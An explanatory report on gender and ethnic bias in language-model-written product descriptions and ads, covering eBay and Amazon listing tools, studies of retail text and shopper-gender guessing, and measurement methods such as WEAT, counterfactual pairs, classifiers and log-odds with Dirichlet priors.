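# Gender and ethnic bias in AI-written product and marketing copy

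## How machines write product and marketing copy, and what counts as bias in it

Marketing copy is text written to sell, such as a slogan or the product description on a shop page. Sellers, shopping platforms and advertisers now use language models to write much of it. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting likely next words, so they repeat patterns in that text, including the ways it describes women, men and ethnic groups. Their copy may praise girls' jeans for their looks and boys' jeans for their strength, or present one dress size as fitting most women. Researchers have studied gender in such copy far more than ethnicity, and much of their evidence comes from models that shops have since replaced.

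### From the seller's form to the shop page

*Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions* (Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues, 2025) describes how eBay's models write from sellers' listings. The researchers, from eBay and two American universities, used real listings from 2023 and 2024. In those years, the models received the seller's title, the category, the item's condition and optional details such as brand, size, colour and style. Clothing listings often also included a "department", such as women's, men's or boys'. A prompt, the written instruction sent with these details, asks for text that informs and persuades. The model writes a paragraph, and the seller reads it and can edit it before the page goes live.

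In an invented example, a parent selling a pair of navy track pants that a child has outgrown types "Navy track pants, stretchy waist, size 5", picks the boys' clothing category and enters "Boys" as the department. The model returns: "Keep your little boy on the move in these tough navy track pants! The stretchy waist fits every active boy, so he is ready for football, climbing and adventure. Order today." The model added the football, climbing and adventure to the details the parent supplied.

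Kelly and colleagues quote a real eBay description of track pants in which the model used the word "boy" four times in one paragraph. The word came from the listing form, and they concede that the model was in a sense only using what it had received. The seller may have had little choice, since eBay at the time sorted all clothing by gender. Two bicycles among their samples suggest how much the department field can affect the wording. One seller had put a black bicycle in the men's department, and the model called it ideal for men who love to cycle. A pink bicycle had no department, and its description addressed any cycling enthusiast. The comparison is loose because the bicycles also differed in colour and size.

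Even if the parent had left the department blank, the model could still have added a boy on its own. In an example from Kelly and colleagues, the model recommended a glass baby bottle to "any mom", although the input mentioned no parent. Newer tools leave more room for such guesses because they ask the seller for less information. eBay's *‘Magical’ Listing Tool Harnesses the Power of AI* describes a first version in which the seller typed a title, and perhaps a category, before the model wrote anything. *eBay Promotes Existing Magical Listing AI As "New," Then Backtracks* (Morton, 2026) reports that since February 2026 eBay has offered a version in which the seller takes photographs instead of typing a title, and the software identifies the item, fills in the details and drafts the listing for review. Amazon also lets sellers start from an image or a few words, and its software tries to fill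 in missing details such as colour, style, theme and occasion.

On a photo-first tool, then, the software itself may have chosen "Boys", though a picture of navy track pants contains very little evidence for it. It is unclear how often these tools assign the wrong group. *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints* (Morton, 2026) includes a complaint from a British Reddit user whose mother photographed an item of girls' clothing and saw eBay's software put it into baby and toddler sizing. She could not then select the right size or finish the listing. Her case shows how an early mistake can block or affect every later step. Kelly and colleagues' data end in July 2024, before eBay released any photo-first version.

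The instruction to sell can also lead a model to overstate who a product suits. The copy for the track pants goes from a fact, the stretchy waist, to the false claim that they are a garment that "fits every active boy". Kelly and colleagues found a similar claim in a description of a size 4 dress as a great fit for most, and one of their expert reviewers attributed such lines to the model "trying to 'sell' the product a little too enthusiastically". Training can also encourage these claims. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Fairness of Large Language Models in E-Commerce* that developers of shopping models often take a general model and train it further on product descriptions, customer reviews and other shop text. In an early example, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Product Descriptions in eCommerce*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the open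 model Llama 2 on real Walmart descriptions. They judged the results partly by how often customers clicked, a measure that counts a flattering cliché as a success whenever it draws clicks.

The seller's review is the last chance to catch biased copy. eBay's *Generative AI-enabled description and background*, a help page from 2023, says that AI "doesn't always get it right" and makes sellers responsible for checking. By using Amazon's proposed text, sellers agree that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate, complete and lawful. Yet Amazon reports that sellers accept the generated content with little or no editing about 90 per cent of the time. The company presents this as a sign of quality, and it may be one, but it also means that shoppers usually read whatever the model wrote about boys. Checking for accuracy is also a poor way to catch bias, because a seller checking the track pants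 would look at the size and colour and find both correct.

eBay's newest tool makes the description easier to skip. *Magical Listing Revisited*, a 2026 test of the tool by the trade site Value Added Resource, found the description field blank by default. If the seller enters nothing, eBay copies the machine-written title into it. The listing then has less sales language, but a group named in the title still appears twice.

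### How much copy this is

According to eBay's *Our Impact*, an undated web page, more than 10 million sellers have used the site's AI features and made over 300 million listings with them. Value Added Resource's *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business* dates those totals to 2025 and notes that they do not show how many sellers kept using the tools or whether the listings were accurate. eBay's *Unwrap Innovation*, a post apparently from the 2025 holiday season, gives a daily rate of more than half a million new listings.

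Amazon says independent sellers used generative AI to create more than 12 million listings on its site in 2025, and elsewhere says more than 900,000 sellers have used its listing tools. Use on Shopify, whose software runs merchants' own web shops, is harder to measure. *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* (Retail TouchPoints, 2026) reports that merchants held nearly 34 million conversations with Shopify's Sidekick assistant that quarter, but a conversation with Sidekick may not be about a product description. Etsy has a tool that suggests titles designed for search, but Retail Dive's coverage of it gave no comparable count.

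All these numbers come from companies with a product to promote, and none is a count of descriptions. eBay's totals cover its AI features generally, so the 300 million listings may include some whose descriptions sellers wrote by hand. Even if the true number of machine-written descriptions is much lower, it is still large, and a few models produce much of the text. A model with a fixed idea about girls can therefore repeat it in every listing it writes, while a copywriter with the same idea affects one catalogue.

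### When the audience is part of the order

A product description is about a product, and any mention of a group of people is incidental. Slogans and targeted advertisements, however, may be written for a particular group. Kelly and colleagues note that advertisements vary more in style, leave more room for creativity and can address particular individuals. An advertiser might ask a model for one slogan for the track pants aimed at mothers and another aimed at fathers. The word "mum" in the first slogan would not be evidence of bias, because the advertiser asked for a slogan aimed at mothers.

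Everything the model adds to the advertiser's request matters when judging bias. Suppose an advertiser asks for two slogans for the same pants, one aimed at mothers and one at fathers. If the slogan for mothers is about easy washing and the one for fathers is about surviving a football match, the model has added assumptions about each audience, including who does the laundry.

Some shop pages now fall between the two forms. Amazon says it adjusts descriptions for individual customers based on their shopping activity. For example, someone who regularly searches for gluten-free products may see "gluten-free" added to a relevant description. The platform infers the audience from the customer's behaviour, without the seller naming one.

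### Kinds of bias and kinds of harm

Researchers use the word "bias" for many things, sometimes without defining it, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. Their categories suit product copy well, and the definitions below follow them closely. The first three samples come from eBay descriptions they quote, and the last two are invented.

| Kind of bias | Meaning | Sample copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Linking a group of people to a trait, role, activity or object as if the link held for the group in general | "a must-have for any mom" (a baby bottle) |
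| Objectification | An unwarranted focus on beauty, the body or sexual appeal | "show off your curvy silhouette" (women's clothing) |
| Exclusionary norm | Wording that presents one kind of person as normal and so leaves others out | "a great fit for most" (a size 4 dress) |
| Erasure | Omitting a group, or mentioning it much less often than others | "Perfect for his first season" (every football in a shop) |
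| Unequal quality | Poorer, duller or less persuasive text for one group | "Built for years of rough play. Order today!" (boys' pants); "Nice pants, size 5." (the same pants for girls) |

Most researchers who study stereotyping test whether a model links a group to a job or a character trait. In the baby bottle example, the model linked mothers to an object. Kelly and colleagues argue that the effect is much the same, because linking mothers to the bottle implies that feeding the baby is their responsibility.

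The researchers counted only bias that the model added. When a seller had listed a skirt as suitable for work, weddings and parties and the model repeated this, they did not call it stereotyping. They also accepted "regular" sizes, because eBay's own form supplies the term. This rule is sensible for judging a model but less helpful to shoppers, who never see the form and read the same words whoever put them there.

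Researchers distinguish two harms from such wording. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives less of something, such as sales, offers or lower prices. Suppose a girl's father reads that the track pants are for boys who love adventure. Portraying boys as the adventurous ones is a representational harm, whether or not he buys the pants. If he leaves the page and pays more for a pair in the girls' department, the extra expense to his family is an allocational harm.

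Kelly and colleagues studied the text but not its effects, so their findings concern the first kind of harm. The findings also suggest how the second could arise, since a group whose descriptions are less persuasive could end up buying or selling less than others. Whether buying less harms shoppers is debatable. A shopper who sees fewer calls to action, which are phrases such as "order today" that urge the reader to buy, has arguably been spared some pressure. Kelly and colleagues similarly warn that persuasion does harm if people buy what they do not want or cannot afford. The seller of the less persuasive listing has a clearer complaint.

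### One text or thousands

Readers can see the problem with the line about the size 4 dress without comparing it to another text, because most shoppers wear another size. Other biases can't be seen in a single description. There is nothing wrong with calling a boy's track pants "tough", or with leaving "order today" out of a description of a girl's pair. A pattern appears only if many descriptions use "tough" often for boys and seldom for girls, or if "order today" and similar phrases appear mostly in descriptions for one gender.

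Small differences take a lot of text to detect. If a model added a call to action to 25 per cent of its boys' descriptions and 20 per cent of its girls', an investigator would need about 1,100 descriptions of each kind to tell those rates apart by the usual statistical conventions (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap). A seller could not notice the difference by reviewing a single draft.

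Erasure and unequal quality nearly always show up only across many descriptions, so Kelly and colleagues left them out of the questions they asked annotators about individual descriptions, to avoid building a case on hand-picked examples. Stereotyping can show up either way. The line about the bottle and "any mom" is a stereotype on its own, but a stereotyped preference for certain adjectives can be visible only across a whole catalogue, because each description seems harmless when read alone.

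### Tailoring or stereotyping?

Few people would object to a page that says the track pants are a boys' size 5. Parents searching for boys' clothes need the word "boys'", and boys' and girls' clothes may be cut differently. Sellers can also reasonably argue that good copy is written for likely buyers. If most people shopping for girls' jeans want to know how they look, a description that leaves this out serves them badly.

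The first objection is that copy written for most people leaves out everyone else. Several of Kelly and colleagues' expert reviewers disliked the phrase "designed exclusively for men" on hats and pyjama pants, which anybody can wear. A girl who wants track pants for climbing finds climbing mentioned in the boys' section. Kelly and colleagues also argue that descriptions, read by millions every week, help define what counts as normal for each group, so a cliché repeated at that scale does more harm than the same cliché in one shop window.

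Taken too far, however, this objection would rule out all marketing, because any statement about whom a product suits leaves somebody out. Some of the first annotators of the eBay descriptions flagged phrases like "great for any baseball fan" as exclusionary, which the researchers attributed to a misunderstanding. A usable standard has to distinguish the baseball fan from the boy who loves adventure. The obvious difference is that a baseball fan likes baseball by definition, while a boy may or may not like climbing.

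A counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for the group named, can make the question more exact. If changing only "Boys" to "Girls" in the input for the track pants turns "tough" and "climbing" into "soft" and "lounging", the garment cannot be the reason. A seller might reply that people who buy girls' track pants do prefer soft ones. Sales records could in principle show whether that is true, but not whether a shop should write for the average buyer in a group when it could simply describe the fabric.

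It probably also matters who introduced the group. A shopper who keeps searching for gluten-free bread has expressed the preference that the page then reflects, so this is one of the clearer cases of tailoring as good service. The parent who entered "Boys" was describing a pair of pants and said nothing about what the next child to wear them would enjoy. When software infers a boy from a photograph of navy cloth and promises him adventure, neither the buyer nor the seller has asked for it, so it is hard to defend the copy as merely serving its audience.

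## Gender associations in retail text and in the models that learn from it

In the invented listing for navy track pants, the model took "Boys" from the seller's form and added football, climbing and adventure. It must have learned those pairings from text, and shop text is a likely source. *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products* (Pessach and Poblete, 2024) examined shop text as it stood in June 2022. People still wrote nearly all of it then, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

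### What sellers wrote in June 2022

Both researchers worked at Amazon and drew a sample of about 8.9 million products with English text and customer reviews from its internal catalogue. They included a product if its title named a gender or used one of a few inclusive words. They put titles with only "girl" or "girls" in one group and titles with only "boy" or "boys" in another, and sorted women's and men's products the same way. Two inclusive groups contained titles that named both genders or used words such as "kids", "toddlers" or "unisex".

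This rule excludes the great majority of Amazon's products, which mention no gender, along with products that use only words like "lady" or "girly". The results therefore cover only how sellers write once they have decided to name a gender or to address everyone, and can't be used to estimate how often sellers make that decision.

Of the products in the sample, 48 per cent named only women or girls, 25 per cent named only men or boys, and 27 per cent were inclusive. For children's products the shares were 45, 19 and 36 per cent. For adult products the paper gives 51, 31 and 28 per cent, which add up to 110. The 28 is probably a misprint for 18, which would bring the total to 100 and make the shares for the two halves of the sample average exactly to the overall ones.

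Sellers named boys most often relative to girls in video games and sports, and least often in beauty and jewellery. Among toys, vehicles and guns were more often for boys, dolls and craft kits were more often for girls, and puzzles, board games and swings were more often aimed at everyone. The most distinctive words for girls' products included "princess", "unicorn", "mermaid" and "purse", and for boys' products "dinosaur", "truck", "construction" and "superhero". Navy was one of the most common colours in boys' products, so software that fills in "Boys" for navy cloth reflects a pattern in listings.

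Some of this skew comes from the products themselves, since a seller has to use the word "princess" to describe a princess dress. The study compares whole groups of products, not the wording used for the same product when it is sold to girls and to boys. To separate differences in wording from differences in products, researchers need counterfactual pairs, which they have since used to study machine-written descriptions.

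### Jobs and skills in the listings

Pessach and Poblete used ESCO, a European taxonomy of jobs and skills, to find occupations in the text. For each occupation, they calculated the percentage of women's, men's and inclusive adult products whose text mentioned it. Some of their results follow.

| Occupation | Women's products | Men's products | Inclusive products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 13.54% | 0.89% | 20.44% |
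| Teacher | 11.96% | 2.91% | 6.09% |
| Doctor | 6.14% | 3.50% | 4.63% |
| Accountant | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| Astronaut | 0.85% | 1.37% | 0.59% |
| Engineer | 0.17% | 1.05% | 0.33% |
| Pilot | 0.91% | 5.11% | 1.55% |
| Carpenter | 0.08% | 2.54% | 0.32% |

Nurses appeared about 15 times as often in women's products as in men's. Carpenters appeared about 30 times as often in men's products, and engineers about six times as often.

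Other results fit the stereotypes less well. Scientists and baristas appeared about equally in men's and women's products. Accountants, a small group in the data, appeared roughly ten times as often in women's products as in men's, and estate agents, vets and doctors also appeared more often in women's products. Nurses appeared most often in the inclusive group. Tools generally leaned towards men, but tools for nurses leaned towards women.

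The paper describes the base of these percentages in two ways. Its example for teachers treats them as shares of all the products that mention a teacher, but the three figures add up to only 21 per cent, not 100. They are also unlikely to be shares of all women's products, since nearly half of those products would then have to name one of the 36 jobs in the full table. The most likely base is the products in each group that mention some occupation. On that reading, the contrasts between men's and women's products still hold, but the figures do not show that one in seven women's products on Amazon is about nursing.

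Matching words to job titles can also go wrong when a word has another meaning. A "cleaner" may be a bottle of detergent, "hunter" a shade of green and "pilot" a style of watch. Even when the match is right, the seller may be responding to the share of women and men in the job. Most nurses are women, so a shop that prints shirts for nurses has a commercial reason to offer many of the shirts in women's sizes.

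ESCO also lists the essential skills for each job, which the researchers used to convert job mentions into skills. Teaching and training accounted for 6.83 per cent in women's products and 1.82 per cent in men's, while engineering accounted for 0.36 per cent in women's and 1.82 per cent in men's. Supervising people, leading and making decisions were all more common in women's products, contrary to the usual stereotype of leadership. But sellers had not necessarily written about leadership, because a mug with a joke about teachers counts towards every skill that ESCO lists as essential to teaching.

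For children's products, Pessach and Poblete searched the text for soft skills from an existing list. The leading skills in girls' toys included creativity, confidence, responsibility, compassion, listening and empathy. In boys' toys they were flexibility, creative thinking, interacting, critical thinking, teamwork and problem solving. The girls' list has more about caring for others and the boys' list more about reasoning, but the division is untidy. "Creativity" is on the girls' list and "creative thinking" is on the boys', which also includes teamwork, a social skill. The paper doesn't give the skills' frequencies, so the size of the differences is unclear.

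### What a machine learns from the listings

Pessach and Poblete next trained word embeddings on the toy listings. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, here a list of 300 coordinates. Training gives similar coordinates to words that appear in similar contexts, so "truck" ends up near "car". The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the words are unrelated.

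To measure bias in these positions, the researchers used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as female and male words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as beauty and technical words. The first step is to calculate how far each target word w leans towards A:

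s(w) = (average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B)

The second step compares the two sets of target words, in one of two ways:

WEAT score = (sum of s over X) − (sum of s over Y)

WEAT effect size = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose "girl" has an average similarity of 0.50 to the beauty words and 0.20 to the technical words, so its lean is 0.30. "Boy" has 0.25 and 0.35, so its lean is −0.10. The difference is 0.40. If one set has four words that lean like "girl" and the other has four that lean like "boy", the WEAT score is 1.6. With eight words in each set, it is 3.2, although the bias is no stronger. The effect size does not grow with the number of words in this way, and it cannot exceed 2. For both measures, zero means that the two sets have the same average lean.

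Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested an embedding built from 840 billion words and word fragments of web text. Female names were closer to family words and male names to career words, with an effect size of 1.81. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Pessach and Poblete did not study ethnicity, so there is no matching figure for retail text. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared 50 job words with American employment statistics. The more strongly the embedding associated a job with women, the more women did that job, with a correlation of 0.90. An embedding can therefore absorb accurate facts about the workforce and unfair generalisations about people by the same process.

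For the toys, Pessach and Poblete trained one embedding on all the listings in their sample and another on the inclusive listings alone. They ran three tests comparing how strongly female and male words were associated with social versus science and technology skills, beauty versus technical products, and "cute" versus "cool" adjectives. The average WEAT result fell from 1.17 in the first embedding to 0.60 in the second. The gap between the similarity of "STEM toys" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) to "girl" and to "boy" fell from 0.169 to 0.039. The similarity between "girl" and "boy" rose from 0.795 to 0.877, an increase of about 10 per cent, which Pessach and Poblete misreport as 110 per cent.

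The fall to 0.60 is good evidence that the choice of listings affects what a model learns about girls and boys, but weaker evidence that the wording does. The inclusive listings covered a different mix of toys, with more puzzles and fewer dolls. The inclusive set was also smaller, and the researchers did not compare it with a random set of the same size. Part of the result also follows from how they chose the listings. Many inclusive titles contain the phrase "boys and girls", which gives the two words the same neighbours and so leads the model to represent them as more similar. Even so, about half of the measured bias remained.

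The number is hard to compare with others because Pessach and Poblete do not specify whether it is a WEAT score or an effect size. WEFE, the software package they used, returns the score by default. WEAT also systematically overestimates bias, according to a proof cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than either figure alone, provided both embeddings went through the same test.

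### Guessing a shopper's gender from a list of purchases

Language models that write copy are far more complex than embeddings. To test whether they link goods to gender, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, asked five of them to guess whether a shopper was male or female. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ 32B, though the paper's abstract mentions six. Their developers have since released stronger models.

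The shoppers were 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States who had donated their Amazon purchase histories for 2018 to 2022 and said that nobody else used their accounts. They had bought an average of 272 items each. Each model received one person's purchases at a time, predicted the person's gender and briefly explained its choice. eBay's model did roughly the reverse when it was given a glass baby bottle and wrote "any mom", but both tasks depend on links between goods and people.

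The models did moderately well, with F1 scores from 0.666 to 0.698. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of that group's members the model finds. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would give about 0.5 on a sample this evenly split.

Luca and colleagues then checked which products were linked to each guess. For Gemma, the most accurate model, the products most strongly linked to guessing a man were computer hardware, electronic devices, steering wheels and shaving products. Those most strongly linked to guessing a woman were bras, skin serum, flasks and hair conditioner, with cooktops and dinnerware also in the top ten. The other models produced similar lists, with car parts and power tools linked to men, and nail polish, make-up and dresses linked to women.

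Luca and colleagues conclude that language models tend to amplify the gender differences in real shopping, though for bras only three of the five models did so. If the paper's figures are natural logarithms, the odds of having bought a bra were about 5 times as high for real women as for real men. Among the shoppers Gemma labelled female, they were nearly 11 times as high as among those it labelled male. The ratio was about 7 for GPT-4o, 6 for QwQ, 5 for Llama and a little over 4 for Claude.

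Some of the models' associations contradicted the purchase data. Medical supplies leaned towards men in the data, but all five models associated them with women. DVD players, vehicle lift kits and accessories for powersport vehicles leaned towards women in the data. The researchers report that every model associated these products with men, although the figure printed for QwQ on lift kits shows the opposite. The lift kit result is weak evidence because the researchers tested many categories, some with only a few dozen entries, and a few odd results will pass a significance test by chance. A broader comparison is more reliable. The models' lists of male goods overlapped with the list from the purchase data by 57 to 62 per cent, and their lists of female goods by 46 to 50 per cent.

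The models' explanations are also full of stereotypes. Gemma mistook one man for a woman, citing items such as tooth whitener, skin moisturiser and hair extensions. It described books as gender-neutral in that case and as a sign of a woman in another. However, such explanations are a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. In one printed example, GPT-4o predicted "male" but gave reasons for thinking the buyer was female.

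In a second run, the researchers told the models to make sure that the answer is "unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Accuracy barely changed, with F1 falling by 0.008 on average. The models gave no answer for 2.2 per cent (QwQ) to 7.1 per cent (GPT-4o) of shoppers, and the scores exclude those cases. Gemma's associations became less predictable, as it now linked socks and home organisers with men, and tea and backpacks with women. But it still linked computer processors with men, and skirts and face make-up with women. The models explained their guesses more cautiously, often adding that the guess was only a matter of probability.

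The instruction seems to have changed the models' explanations more than their guesses. But the second prompt, as printed, also omitted the request for an explanation, which may account for some of the difference. The task was also contradictory, because it is hardly possible to guess a person's gender from their shopping without generalising about what men and women buy. A copywriting model can follow the instruction more easily, because it can describe the track pants without mentioning a child.

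*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had nine models guess gender from the social circumstances that affect people's health. Smaller models generally guessed with more confidence, which the researchers interpret as heavier reliance on stereotypes. Large models with further training on medical text were more biased than the originals. If retail text has the same effect, a general model with acceptable results could become more biased after a retailer trains it on product descriptions, as researchers trained Llama 2 on Walmart's. Medical and retail text may not have the same effect, but a retailer could check by testing its model before and after training.

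### Does the retail text cause the links?

Sellers' text linked certain goods to one gender in 2022, and language models released later make many of the same links. Neither study tested whether the models learned them from the listings. Models are also trained on news, fiction, forums and encyclopaedias, which associate women with buying make-up and men with repairing cars. Sellers may have drawn on the same culture, in which case the listings and the models would resemble each other even if no model had been trained on a listing.

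Solid experimental evidence supports the more general claim that training text causes gender bias. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) took 20 years of *New York Times* articles and identified the 10,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, that contributed most to the link between men and science. When they removed those articles and retrained an embedding, its WEAT effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing randomly chosen articles almost never made a significant difference. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so a retailer could not find the equivalent listings with a simple word search. The experiment also exposed a weakness in WEAT, which is that rare words such as "hers" and "astronomy" shift easily in the embedding, so a few articles can change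 the whole score.

Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models. *Pythia* (2023) took partly trained models and repeated the last 7 per cent of their training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. Stereotyping fell at all four model sizes, and the largest model came to favour the less stereotyped answer on a test that matches pronouns to jobs. The rest of the training data stayed the same, so the pronouns must have caused the change.

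Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words. They added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, and measured bias fell clearly. When they duplicated the same number of random sentences as a control, bias fell only slightly. These models fill in missing words and are too limited to test on realistic tasks, so the result may not carry over fully to a model that writes advertisements.

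None of these experiments used shop text, which has different gender proportions from ordinary text. In the collection that Trhlik and colleagues used, male words were twice as common as female ones, while the Amazon sample had nearly twice as many products for women and girls as for men and boys. A general model is therefore first trained on text with more male words, and only further training on listings would expose it mainly to the retail pattern.

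Obvious word pairings do not explain all of the bias either. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tested models on sentences chosen to avoid words with a gender association. Most of the models still preferred "he" for someone who "monitors the overheads continuously" and for someone who wandered restlessly until dusk. Removing every use of words like "princess" and "dinosaur" from the listings might therefore still leave a model with a gender preference that nobody can trace to particular words.

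A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without retail listings, and compare the descriptions it writes for the same products. That would be expensive for a large model, but a retailer that already trains a smaller one on its own catalogue could train it on two versions of the catalogue. Customer reviews would need the same test, because developers also train shopping models on them and they contain their own biases.

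## How bias in copy is measured

Researchers measure bias in copy by counting phrases, training classifiers, comparing word frequencies, or having people or other models read the text. A retailer could use these methods to compare the descriptions its model writes after training on two versions of a catalogue. They can also be used to check whether a shop writes differently for girls and boys. The same copy can show bias on one measure but not on another.

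### Counting phrases from a list

The investigator starts with a set of descriptions and a list of telltale phrases. A program then works out what share of each group's descriptions contain at least one of them. Kelly and colleagues measured calls to action on eBay in this way, with a list that includes "don't miss out", "why wait", "order today" and "get this". To check whether a gap between two groups could be chance, the usual test divides it by the amount it would typically vary at random:

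z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of descriptions, and p is the share in both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about one time in 20. If 250 of 1,000 boys' descriptions and 200 of 1,000 girls' descriptions contain a call to action, z is 2.68.

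The accuracy of the result depends on the list of phrases. "Get this" also matches "get this party started" in the description of a birthday banner, where it isn't urging anyone to buy. For a separate list of phrases about body size, such as "fits most women", Kelly and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen matches for each phrase and found no false alarms. Checking matches doesn't reveal phrases missing from the list, such as "flatters everyone who tries it on". To estimate how many are missed, somebody has to read descriptions in which the program found nothing.

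Missed phrases distort a comparison most when the list misses more of them in copy for one group than for another. Suppose a model writes "order today" in copy for men and "treat yourself" in copy for women. The eBay list doesn't include "treat yourself", so the count would show more sales pressure on men even if both groups got the same amount.

A word list also covers only the biases that its compilers thought of. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people of various ethnic groups and genders, then counted words from an existing list of stereotypes about Black people. The models used only the listed words that sound neutral or complimentary, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used listed words more often for White characters than for Black ones. The models also produced flattering clichés that the list did not cover,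 such as praise for Black women's resilience, so someone relying on the count alone would wrongly conclude that GPT-3.5 did not stereotype Black people. Marketing copy is nearly all flattering, so checking it against a list of insults would turn up almost nothing.

### Changing only the group

Phrase counts from real listings do not separate bias in the wording from differences between the products. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because their inputs differ only in the group named. Kelly and colleagues made such pairs for 50 products and had each of two models write 500 descriptions per pair, or 25,000 per model. They needed this many because a model's wording varies at random, even when the input stays the same.

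They then trained a simple classifier to guess from each description which group the input had named. A classifier of this kind works in four steps:

1. Software masks the gendered words, such as "boys" and "ladies", so that they cannot give away the answer.
2. It turns each description into counts of words and two-word phrases.
3. From descriptions with known labels, the classifier learns a weight for each word or phrase, positive if it points to boys and negative if it points to girls.
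4. It adds up the weights in descriptions it has not seen before and guesses the group from the total.

The eBay classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and its most heavily weighted words showed where the differences were.

High accuracy shows that the two sets of text differ, but not that the difference is harmful. If a model opened every boys' description with "Introducing" and every girls' description with "Discover", a classifier could score 100 per cent on that harmless difference alone. Harmful copy can also produce low accuracy. If 2 per cent of the girls' descriptions mentioned a "flattering silhouette", none of the boys' did, and the text was otherwise the same, even the best possible classifier would be right only 51 per cent of the time, because it would have to guess on nearly all the descriptions. The classifier's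 word weights are therefore more useful than its accuracy score.

The score also depends on the products and the masking. Kelly and colleagues chose their 50 products from descriptions that expert reviewers had highlighted, so the 90 per cent figure is not an estimate for eBay as a whole. If the masking misses a word like "mum", the classifier can score well on that word alone. Some products also have no sensible counterpart for another gender. For example, changing the department on maternity jeans to "Men" mostly tests how a model handles a strange request.

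Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test, under which a model is fair only if its output stays the same when the group changes. Their software scores how similar two responses are in meaning, and the model fails if the score is below a threshold set in advance. Each test also records the model's settings and any earlier conversation, because both can affect the result. The test is hard to apply to product copy, because copy for boys' jeans should say that they are boys' jeans, and two descriptions written from the same input will differ somewhat anyway. A shop could set the threshold by measuring how much descriptions from the same input differ, but it would still have to read the failures to learn which differences matter.

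### Finding the words that differ

Marked words are words that appear significantly more often in text about one group than in text about a comparison group. Cheng and colleagues developed this way of measuring bias to avoid needing a list of stereotypes. The name comes from linguistics, where the "unmarked" form is the one people treat as the default. The researchers used men and White people as the defaults, so a word counted as typical of Asian women, for example, only if it distinguished them from both.

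The calculation follows a method first designed for political speech, which compares the log-odds of each word in two sets of text. Suppose that "durable" appears 60 times in 10,000 words of men's copy and 20 times in 10,000 words of women's. The odds of a word are its uses divided by the number of other words:

- Men's copy: 60 ÷ 9,940 = 0.00604
- Women's copy: 20 ÷ 9,980 = 0.00200

The men's odds are about three times the women's, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.10. The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical, so swapping the two counts would give −1.10. The variance depends mainly on the counts and is approximately 1/60 + 1/20, or 0.0667, which makes the standard deviation 0.258. Dividing the unrounded log ratio by the standard deviation gives a z-score of about 4.27, so "durable" is a marked word for men's copy.

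Rare words are difficult to rank by log odds. Suppose "windproof" appears five times in the men's copy and never in the women's. Its odds in the women's copy are zero, and zero has no logarithm. If the analyst treats the difference as infinite, "windproof" goes to the top of the ranking, even though all five uses would land in the same set about 6 per cent of the time if each were equally likely to land in either.

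A Dirichlet prior deals with this by adding imaginary uses of each word to both sets before comparing them. A flat prior adds the same small number for every word. An informative prior takes the numbers from a body of background text, so common words get more. With the prior, the formulas are:

log-odds difference = ln[(a + w) ÷ (A + W − a − w)] − ln[(b + w) ÷ (B + W − b − w)]

z = log-odds difference ÷ √[1/(a + w) + 1/(b + w)]

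Here a and b are how many times the word actually appears in each of the two sets, A and B are the total word counts of those sets, w is the number of imaginary uses of the word, and W is the total number of imaginary words. Suppose the background is 10,000 words of general shop copy, in which "durable" appears 40 times and "windproof" twice. "Durable" now counts as 100 uses against 60, and "windproof" as seven against two.

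| Word and prior | Log-odds difference | z |
|---|---|---|
| "durable", no prior | 1.10 | 4.27 |
| "durable", 10,000-word background | 0.51 | 3.14 |
| "durable", 100,000-word background | 0.09 | 1.35 |
| "windproof", no prior | undefined | undefined |
| "windproof", 10,000-word background | 1.25 | 1.56 |

With the smaller background, "durable" stays well above 1.96, while "windproof" gets a finite score below that threshold. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) recommends an informative prior because it picks out real differences in common words without exaggerating random ones in rare words. Some researchers also remove rare words altogether. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) included only words used at least 100 times.

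In the third row of the table, the men's and women's copy is unchanged and the background text uses "durable" at the same rate, but the background text is ten times as long and the word is no longer significant. A large prior can outweigh a small sample, so a report on marked words should give the prior's size.

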